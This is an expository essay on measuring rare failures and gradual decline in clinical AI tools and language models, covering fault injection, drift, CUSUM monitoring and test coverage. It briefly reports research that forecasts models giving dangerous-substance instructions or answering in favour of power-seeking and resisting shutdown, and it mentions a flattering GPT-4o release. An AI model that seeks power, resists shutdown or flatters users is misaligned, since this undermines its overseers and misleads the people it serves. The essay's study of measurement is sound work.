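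In fault injection, testers break something on purpose and observe whether the controls respond. They can then measure a control without waiting years for a real fault. Suppose the hospital interrupts the laboratory feed 300 times and the automatic message arrives every time. By the rule of three, the message fails in at most 1% of such interruptions. If the feed fails twice a year, the hospital can expect at most one unannounced outage in 50 years. But this estimate applies only to faults like the ones tested. If the testers switched off the feed but left the network running, they never tested the case in which a broken network switch stops both the results and the message.

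### Correcting for a biased sample

Importance sampling makes it possible to test dangerous cases more often than they occur and still estimate the true failure rate. Each failure receives a weight that corrects for how much the test overrepresents it. If p(x) is the probability of case x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from n test cases is:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

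Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails on the case and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has two record numbers after a transfer from another hospital. The tool attaches the alert to the wrong record for 10% of these patients and never for anyone else, so the true rate is 1 in 10,000. An ordinary test of 2,000 patients would include about two transferred patients and would most likely find no failure. Instead, the hospital tests 1,000 transferred patients and 1,000 others, and sees 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which gives:

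(100 × 0.002) / 2,000 = 0.0001

This is exactly the true rate. Without the weights, the hospital would have reported a failure rate of 5%.

The method works well here because the hospital knew which patients to look for. One unexpected failure among the 1,000 other patients would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to eleven times its previous value. Even with no such failure, the upper bound from the rule of three is 3 in 1,000 among those patients, which is 30 times the estimated overall rate. Importance sampling therefore estimates the risk from a known danger precisely but leaves most of the uncertainty about unknown dangers in place.

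With a language model, testers often don't know which cases to favour. They want a sampler, a program that produces the rare behaviour often but in the same forms and proportions as the original model. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared ways to build one. They collected 50 million short responses from a small model to each of 20 prompts, a billion in total, and looked for seven simple behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with frequencies from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. Because they had so many real examples of each behaviour, they could check how closely each sampler matched the original model.

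None of the methods was accurate while using little compute. Writing special instructions for the model took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training the model on real examples of the behaviour kept improving the results, which caught up after about a million runs. But a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses appears only about ten times in a million ordinary runs, and the methods were meant to avoid needing that many runs. Another method, which alters the model's internal activity, sometimes produced nonsense containing a swear word, which counts as swearing but provides little evidence of how the original model swears.

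Samplers that matched the original model more closely also gave more accurate estimates of how often the behaviour occurred. If a sampler almost never produces one form of the behaviour, a test of ordinary size will probably miss that form, and weighting cannot correct for missing examples. Results were worse for harder behaviours. The model encouraged suicide in fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses to the prompt, and when Xun and colleagues tried to elicit this with an explicit instruction, they never reached their minimum success rate of 10%.

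### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures may still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict what will happen when a model receives many more queries. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so they measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer once might still produce a harmful answer in 1 of 1,000 attempts.

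The forecast depends on the queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

One way to forecast rare failures is to take the ten highest scores in a test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums and minimums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries.

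As an illustration, suppose the hospital tests 1,000 queries to the language model that summarises its sepsis procedure. The unwanted behaviour is giving a wrong dose. At the level that 1 query in 100 reaches, the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. At the level that 1 in 1,000 reaches, it is 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and a straight line means that it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase:

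| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

The worst query accounts for only part of the risk. If 100,000 queries each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a wrong dose, the chance of at least one wrong dose would be 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the combined risk of all queries, and how many queries exceed a given probability of failure.

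They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

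A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was even larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous, because a developer might release a model based on them. The fit uses only ten points, so a few unusual queries in the test can tilt the line.

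Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but excludes other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and searched them for a key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the probability for the worst query would exceed one half. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist a shutdown, though a model's answers may not match its actions.

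All the forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if an attacker learns from failed attempts, or if the hospital tests the summaries with questions from adult wards and then gives the program to the children's ward, where doses depend on body weight. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas widely used models receive billions a day. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive.

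## Gradual failures that raise no alarm

If the sepsis tool's detection rate falls steadily from 80% to 70% over a year, it averages 75%, and the tool misses 500 cases, 100 more than if the rate had stayed at 80%. If the tool instead stops completely for one day, it misses five or six patients with sepsis, about four of whom it would normally have flagged. The outage triggers the automatic message. The gradual decline loses more than 20 times as many alerts, but nothing obvious goes wrong on any single day.

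The slide causes only about 25 of the 100 extra misses in the first half of the year. If the rate then stays at 70% throughout the following year, there will be another 200 extra misses. A hospital that notices the slide after six months can still prevent most of them.

### Changed inputs and changed meanings

The simplest cause of a gradual failure is a change in the data that reaches the model. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of laboratory values that shift because of new instruments. If a new machine reads lactate 10% too low, some patients who would have scored just above the alert threshold will score just below it. Results still arrive on time and in the right format, so the hospital's check on the data feed finds no problem.

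A hospital can look for changed inputs without waiting for diagnoses by comparing this month's values with last year's, and it will usually find some. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found substantial changes across 455,496 emergency visits to an Australian hospital over six years. Telling which changes matter is harder. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a large shift can be harmless, depending on how it moves cases relative to the model's decision boundary. If the hospital opens a maternity ward, the average age of its patients drops sharply, but the tool may work as well as before for everyone else. The lactate error is much smaller, but it affects the patients closest to the threshold.

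The inputs can also keep their values while their meaning changes, which engineers call concept drift. Because doctors order lactate tests mainly when they are worried, a model may learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts testing everyone with a fever, the order becomes a much weaker warning sign. A comparison of inputs would show more lactate tests, but only confirmed diagnoses would show that the tool had become less accurate. *Validation is not enough* argues that clinical use rarely preserves the conditions of a validation study because workflows, documentation and treatment keep changing.

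### When the tool affects its own data

A tool that influences treatment also influences the records people later use to judge it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives a group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the treatment, and they die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, its prediction for the group falls to 0%. The model now looks more accurate, although some of these patients might have lived with treatment.

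A useful tool can appear to become less accurate when treatment prevents the illness it predicts. Suppose the sepsis tool still flags 1,600 of 2,000 patients, but early treatment stops the infection in 400 of the 1,600 before it meets the definition of sepsis. The records then contain 1,200 flagged cases and 400 missed ones, and the detection rate appears to have fallen from 80% to 75%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with an unchanged model. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent detection rate was about 40% below its true value. A hospital that relied on the lower figure might abandon a tool that was preventing illness. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that a harmful model can also keep its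 accuracy after release, so accuracy alone can't show whether patients benefit.

Retraining can make matters worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a loop in which people act on a model's predictions and their decisions then affect the data used to retrain it. If nobody diagnoses the 100 patients a year whom both the tool and the staff miss, their records will show no sepsis, and a model retrained on those records will learn to classify similar patients as not having it.

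Ansari and colleagues show that treatment prompted by alerts doesn't distort one measure, the share of patients without an alert who turn out to have sepsis, as long as the tool affects care only through its alerts. If the tool's misses rise from 400 to 600 a year, this share rises by about half. The hospital still has to diagnose the missed patients to count them. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would give a cleaner comparison, but it could put those patients at risk once the tool had become part of normal care.

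### Errors that build up in records

A small error rate can also grow when each output becomes the next input. Pan and colleagues warn that AI agents can degrade evidence by repeatedly summarising it, and that they can keep retrieving unsupported statements from their memory.

Suppose a language model writes a handover summary for each patient at every shift change, three times a day, working from the previous summary. Each time, there is a 1% chance that it drops the patient's penicillin allergy, and once the allergy is gone it doesn't come back. After a week, or 21 summaries, the chance that it has disappeared is:

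1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

Testers who checked single summaries would find them 99% accurate, and would see the failure only if they ran the whole chain. A simple remedy in this case is to have the program write every summary from the original record, which keeps the chance that the current one lacks the allergy at 1%. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend passing on excerpts from the source and keeping the number of handovers low.

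### Loss of skill

People who rely on a tool may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

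Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool, but working conditions changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the statistical adjustment missed. Busier doctors may also have spent less time inspecting the bowel, and Zhou notes that the study doesn't report inspection times.

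Another result from the study gives some support to these objections. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they found before they had it. If lost skill were the only cause, the tool would have made up for only half of the loss. A change in patients or workload would lower detection rates both with and without the AI. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could also be due to chance.

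A later trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar tool. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool and 27.2% after they stopped. These figures make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but do not rule out a smaller one.

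Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish conditions are more relevant to a hospital worried about outages, since an outage interrupts people who use the tool every day. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

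### Why detection is slow

Suppose the hospital wants to tell a detection rate of 70% from a steady 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

n = [(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.458) / 0.10]² ≈ 109

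The hospital has between five and six cases a day, so this takes about 20 days. Smaller falls take much longer, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases:

| Detection rate falls from 80% to | Cases needed | Whole hospital | Subgroup with 100 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 109 | 20 days | 13 months |
| 75% | about 420 | 11 weeks | 4 years |
| 78% | about 2,530 | 15 months | 25 years |

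The last column matters because a decline may be confined to one group. If 100 of the 2,000 sepsis patients are on dialysis and detection falls to 70% only in that group, the hospital's overall rate drops by half a percentage point. Nobody would notice that drop in the total, and detecting the decline by tracking dialysis patients separately takes over a year.

These times also assume that the hospital learns each diagnosis immediately. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of delayed outcomes on monitoring, using a simulated mental-health classifier whose accuracy was declining. The monitor gave an alarm soon after the decline began when outcomes were available immediately, but gave none during the simulation when they arrived a month late. This result was almost inevitable because the simulation covered only about 34 days, but many medical outcomes do take months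 to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

Undiagnosed patients can hide a decline in the tool's detection rate. At first, the tool flags 1,600 of 2,000 patients with sepsis and the staff find 300 of the 400 it misses, so the hospital knows of 1,900 cases and calculates a detection rate of 84%. Later, the tool flags only 1,400 of 2,000, and the staff, who now rely on it more, find just 300 of the 600 it misses. The hospital knows of 1,700 cases and calculates a rate of 82%. The true rate has fallen by ten percentage points but the measured rate by only two, because the staff also miss more patients and the calculation leaves those patients out. Regular expert review of a random sample of patients without a sepsis diagnosis would help reveal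 the difference.

### A cumulative-sum chart

The hospital could repeat the 109-case test every month, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will then give a false alarm about once every 20 months, and each month's test ignores the evidence from earlier months. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, updates a running score after every case instead. For the sepsis tool, the rules could be:

- The score starts at 0.
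- Each sepsis case the tool missed adds 3 points.
- Each case it flagged subtracts 1 point, but the score never goes below 0.
- The hospital investigates when the score reaches 30.

At a detection rate of 80%, ten cases typically include two misses and eight successes, so the score tends to fall by 2. At 70%, they typically include three misses and seven successes, so it tends to rise by 2. The score can't fall below zero, so a good year can't offset later misses and hide a decline.

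The points are rounded log-likelihood ratios. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at a detection rate of 70% as at 80%, and ln 1.5 is about 0.41. A success is 0.875 times as likely, and ln 0.875 is about −0.13. Their ratio is roughly 3 to −1. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the same method to find where a language model starts making things up, and cites the classical result that log-likelihood ratios give the shortest detection delay.

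The hospital has to choose the threshold. For this chart, the average times are:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms at a steady 80% | Delay after a sudden drop to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 months | 13 days |
| 30 | 16 months | 3 weeks |
| 40 | nearly 6 years | 1 month |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and the delay only 2.4 times as long, which is worthwhile if staff would soon ignore a chart that gave a false alarm every three months. It is less worthwhile for small groups. For the 100 dialysis patients, it lengthens the average delay from eight months to 20. But if each of 20 such groups had its own chart with the lower threshold, the charts together would again produce a false alarm about every three months.

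A gradual decline in the detection rate is harder to catch than a sudden drop. The score still tends to return to zero until the rate falls below 75%, so the first few months may pass without an alarm.

Real data also fit the assumptions less well. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) set CUSUM thresholds with a standard formula and met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 configurations, but in the worst case false alarms were about five times as frequent as planned. A more careful calibration controlled false alarms better but lengthened the detection delay by a median factor of 1.22. Ansari and colleagues cite simulations in which feedback made a CUSUM method less effective as clinicians trusted the model more, because successful treatment changed the outcomes the method relied on.

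### Weak performance that went unnoticed

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the medical-records company Epic. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of it. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis (67%) while giving alerts for 18% of all stays, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute.

Nobody had measured the model's earlier performance in the same way, so the test can't show a decline, although the case is sometimes taken for an example of drift. Much of the disagreement with Epic concerned what counted as sepsis. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan news item, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition based on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Hospitals could use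 the model for years without seeing the problem, because its output never looked broken.

Later tests of the same model gave widely different results. Researchers often measure such models by AUC, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

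In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which it trains on each hospital's own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold for this setting ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

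These figures may be somewhat too favourable. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures, which the alerts may have influenced, and they couldn't count untreated patients. Even so, the new version did better at every site, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Many hospitals would also have had no figures of their own to prompt a change. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check for drift continuously.

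Poor monitoring isn't limited to hospitals. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic explained why its Claude models had been giving worse answers since early August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until a routine change on 29 August sent more requests the wrong way. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
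- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A code change in late August exposed a hidden compiler fault, which sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. An earlier workaround had been masking the fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

All three bugs began abruptly, but their effects were small or scattered enough to look like ordinary variation. Suppose an evaluation normally has an 80% pass rate and every request affected by the routing error fails. With 0.8% of requests affected, the pass rate falls to 79.4%. Detecting that drop would take about 24,000 test questions, by the formula used for the sepsis tool. The problem was far more visible to some users, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of people using Claude Code,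 Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message.

Anthropic says its evaluations failed to capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Users' complaints led to the investigation, as they had with OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o release earlier that year. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve users, where they can detect faults such as the routing error. It also added a test for unexpected characters.

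### Controls for slow and sudden failures

A control that works well against an outage may do nothing about a slow decline:

| Control | Slow loss of accuracy | Sudden outage |
|---|---|---|
| Message when laboratory results stop | No help, because results still arrive | Warns staff within minutes |
| CUSUM chart of confirmed cases | Can detect it within weeks or months | Far too slow |
| Same old records run through the tool every day | Detects changes in the tool, but not in the patients | Detects a tool that gives no answer |
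| Return to the previous version | Helps only if a new version caused the decline | Often restores service quickly |
| Retraining on recent patients | Can help if the diagnoses are reliable | No help |
| Practice without the tool | Maintains and measures staff skill | Prepares staff to take over |

Whether to retrain the tool or return to an earlier version depends on the cause. If a software update broke the tool, going back is the quickest fix. If the patients have changed, the previous version may fit them even less well. If the new laboratory machine is reading lactate too low, the hospital should correct the machine, because retraining would build its error into the model.

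Automatic retraining at every alarm is risky. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a program that could retrain a model, alert a person, or restore an earlier version. On one stream of simulated data, it retrained 60 times across 30 runs before the planned change in the data, while a simpler program retrained 510 times. Some of these retrainings may have been justified, because the data also contained other changes.

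A slow decline in staff skill can also make a later outage more harmful. Suppose the hospital's staff, working without the tool, would miss 10% of sepsis patients at first and 30% after several years of using it. If a faulty update then stops the tool for a day in all 200 hospitals that use it, about 1,100 patients with sepsis depend on the staff alone. The staff would miss about 330 of them, compared with about 110 if they had kept their original skill.

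An outage plan that relies on nurses returning to manual checks will therefore work only as well as they can currently do those checks, which the hospital can measure in advance. It could give nurses past patient records without the tool's scores and ask which patients need urgent attention. About 25 sepsis cases, mixed with others, would be enough for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% miss rate from a 10% one. Nurses on a busy ward have less time and more interruptions than in this exercise, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

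## What test coverage measures and how well it predicts bug finding

If the supplier of the sepsis tool reports 100% test coverage, the hospital still has to ask what the supplier counted, because the same tests can cover every item on one list and almost none on another. For the table below, the hospital has listed 40 failure modes and 200 situations in which the tool must work, such as "transplant patient on the children's ward".

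| Coverage of | Formula | How 100% can leave another kind near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | Lines executed / executable lines | One patient may execute every line of the program that runs the model, but represents 1 of 200 situations (0.5%) |
| Branches | Outcomes of yes/no decisions taken / all such outcomes | Two patients may be enough, which is 1% of situations |
| Neurons | Neurons activated at least once / all neurons | A few dozen records may be enough, with no test of the phones or the laboratory feed |
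| Situations | Situations tested / situations listed | Past records may cover all 200, with no test of what happens when a part breaks |
| Requirements or failure modes | Entries with a test / entries listed | All 40 tests may use the same patient, so again 0.5% of situations |
| Dangerous failures (diagnostic coverage) | Rate of dangerous failures that built-in checks detect / rate of all dangerous failures | A check may detect every failure of the feed before anyone has tested the model |

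Diagnostic coverage comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. It describes how well built-in checks catch dangerous failures while the system is running, and it weights each failure by how often it happens. Suppose the laboratory feed stops twice a year, which the hospital's automatic message detects. It also has nine other dangerous failure modes that nothing detects, each occurring once in 50 years:

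diagnostic coverage = 2 / (2 + 9 × 0.02) ≈ 92%

The message detects only one failure mode in ten, but that mode accounts for 92% of the dangerous failures. The calculation suits hardware with known failure rates. If the hospital also counted the 400 sepsis patients the model misses each year, and no built-in check detected those misses, the share of dangerous failures detected would fall to about 0.5%.

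### Lines, branches and deliberate faults

Suppose the hospital has a simple backup rule for when the model is down. The program gives a patient 2 points for a temperature above 38.3 °C and 2 points for a lactate level above 2, and it alerts the nurse if the total is at least 4.

A test case for a patient with a fever and high lactate runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. But each of the three decisions has a yes and a no outcome, and this case produces only the yes outcomes, so branch coverage is 3/6, or 50%. Adding a second patient with neither sign brings branch coverage to 100%.

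If the programmer had typed "at least 2" instead of "at least 4", both tests would still pass, because the patient with both signs would still get an alert and the patient with neither still wouldn't. But on the ward, the rule would alert for every patient whose only sign is a fever.

A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, might have caught this mistake, depending on how the programmer structured the code. It requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, requires this coverage for the most critical programs. If the programmer had written the rule as a single decision and typed "fever or high lactate" instead of "fever and high lactate", testers would have needed to include a patient with a fever alone. In the version with points, each decision has only one condition, so the stricter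 measure requires nothing beyond branch coverage.

Mutation testing checks the tests more directly. Testers insert small faults into the program, called mutants, and count how many of them make a test fail:

mutation score = mutants detected / mutants inserted

In the backup rule, the two tests detect a mutant that changes "at least 4" to "more than 4", because the patient with both signs has exactly 4 points, but they miss one that changes the 4 to a 2. No test could detect a change from 4 to 3, because the total can only be 0, 2 or 4, so a mutation score of 100% is sometimes impossible. If the tests ran the program without checking whether it sent an alert, line coverage would still be 100%, but none of these mutants would make a test fail.

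Mutants are a substitute for real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* that a good test suite detects real faults, but nobody usually knows all the real faults in a program.

Coverage and mutation scores can be far apart in practice. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, examined popular JavaScript projects whose tests include snapshots, meaning comparisons with a saved earlier output. The median project's tests executed 86.7% of statements, but the median mutation score was only 36.5%. Mutants in code that the tests never execute always survive, and a second version of the score leaves them out:

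mutation score for covered code = mutants detected / mutants in executed code

If tests detect 40 of 100 mutants and 80 of the 100 are in executed code, the ordinary score is 40% and the score for executed code alone is 50%. Unexecuted code probably explains only a small part of the gap that Fujita and colleagues found, since it made up about 13% of the median project. Tests probably ran the code containing most of the surviving mutants without failing.

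### Coverage and bug finding in ordinary programs

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), is the best-known study of whether coverage predicts bug finding. They built 31,000 test suites by randomly sampling tests from five large Java systems, then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected.

Suites with higher coverage detected more mutants, with a moderate to high correlation. But suite size could explain much of this, because a suite of 3,000 tests will usually execute more code and detect more faults than a suite of 30. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation was typically low (below 0.4 on their scale) to moderate (0.4 to 0.7). Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than simple ones.

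Holding suite size constant shows only whether, of two suites with the same number of tests, the one with higher coverage is also better at finding faults. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) objects that developers seldom face that choice, and instead uses a large set of open-source projects to examine how well coverage predicts the quality of a single suite. Statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, was the best predictor of mutants detected, ahead of branch and path coverage.

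The two results are compatible. Coverage may well distinguish a project that tests 20% of its code from one that tests 90%, but still be a poor guide to whether a suite with 88% coverage is better than one with 85%.

### Tests written by language models

Many developers now have language models write their tests, which changes what coverage can show. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 pieces of Java code, each in a version with a real bug and a repaired version. Eleven language models, two of them in two settings, wrote tests for every version, producing 8,268 suites with about 101,000 tests in total. A suite counted as finding the bug if at least one test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

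When the models wrote tests from the repaired code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also found more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, and it didn't change when every suite had ten tests. Mutation score correlated with bug finding equally well. But these correlations rest on only 13 points, one for each model setting, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2, so coverage could help someone choose a model but not choose among that model's suites.

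When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. One example shows why. A Java function should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even when they are stored in different formats. The faulty version reported that they were different. A model wrote a test requiring the result "equal" when given the repaired code, but "different" when given the faulty code. Both tests execute the relevant lines, but the second passes only while the bug is there.

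The same could happen with the hospital's backup rule. A language model that reads "at least 2" may write a test that expects an alert for a patient with a fever alone. The suite would then have full coverage, every test would pass, and a programmer who later corrected the 2 to a 4 would see a test fail. Mutation testing doesn't solve this, because it starts from a suite that passes on the existing code, so testers would have to remove the tests that expose the bug. Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring directly how many known bugs the tests find. For the hospital, a simpler precaution is to give the model the written rule as well as the code, and have a nurse or doctor check the expected results.

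Contrary to the 2014 study, Zhao and colleagues also found little sign that larger suites were better. They attribute this to how the suites were built, since drawing more tests from a shared pool almost always adds something, whereas a language model writes more tests mainly when the code has more behaviour to test.

Coverage seems to do much worse in a September 2026 study of Python code, *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues). Ten model configurations wrote tests for 100 small program units, using four different prompts. The correlation with mutation score was 0.11 for line coverage and 0.10 for branch coverage.

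This low figure is partly a ceiling effect. Median line coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt, and when nearly all suites have the same coverage, it can't explain why some detect more mutants than others. Only one combination averaged below 95% line coverage. It averaged 89% and also had the lowest mutation score, 84%. The study is therefore good evidence that coverage stops being informative when nearly all suites are close to full coverage, but weak evidence that coverage never matters. The figures also exclude suites that failed to run, which made up more than 80% of the suites for one configuration.

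### Counting neurons

Line coverage is almost useless for a neural network. The program that runs the network performs the same few calculations for every input, so testing it on one patient's data may execute every line. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units, called neurons, affect one another.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

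neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold at least once / all neurons

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100% of neurons, and adds that testers can still find unusual behaviour after reaching full coverage. High coverage seemed harder to reach in the DeepXplore experiments, where 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The score depends on the network and on the threshold a neuron's output must exceed to count as covered. With the same tests, a neuron whose highest output is 0.3 is covered at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5.

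Researchers then proposed finer measures. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

section coverage = sections reached / (k × number of neurons)

Another measure counts neurons that the tests push outside their training range. Such measures are harder to fully satisfy, but that alone doesn't make them better at finding faults.

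Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared the robustness of 100 image-recognition networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Robustness here means how well a network withstands tiny changes to an image that are designed to mislead it. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29. All networks for a given kind of image received the same test images, so these differences in coverage came from the networks and not from the tests. The result is a good reason not to treat high coverage as a sign of a robust network, but it provides little evidence about whether one set of tests finds more faults than another.

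Retraining gives a second kind of evidence, because developers often improve a network by training it further on inputs it got wrong. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) retrained networks on generated images that had raised coverage and, separately, on generated images that hadn't. They found no significant difference in quality between the resulting networks.

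Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They used ordinary images instead of deliberately misleading ones. Because similar mistakes may share a cause, they grouped the misclassified images by similarity and treated each group as one fault. They then took 60 samples of images at each of several sizes and checked whether samples with higher coverage contained more faults. For one network that sorts colour photographs, the correlation between neuron coverage and faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.22 depending on sample size, and was never statistically significant. Most of the finer coverage measures did no better. With 60 samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so a weak relationship could still exist.

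One measure that ignores neurons did somewhat better. Geometric diversity describes each image by a list of numbers, its features, and calculates how different the images in a set are from one another. With V as the table of features, one row per image:

diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

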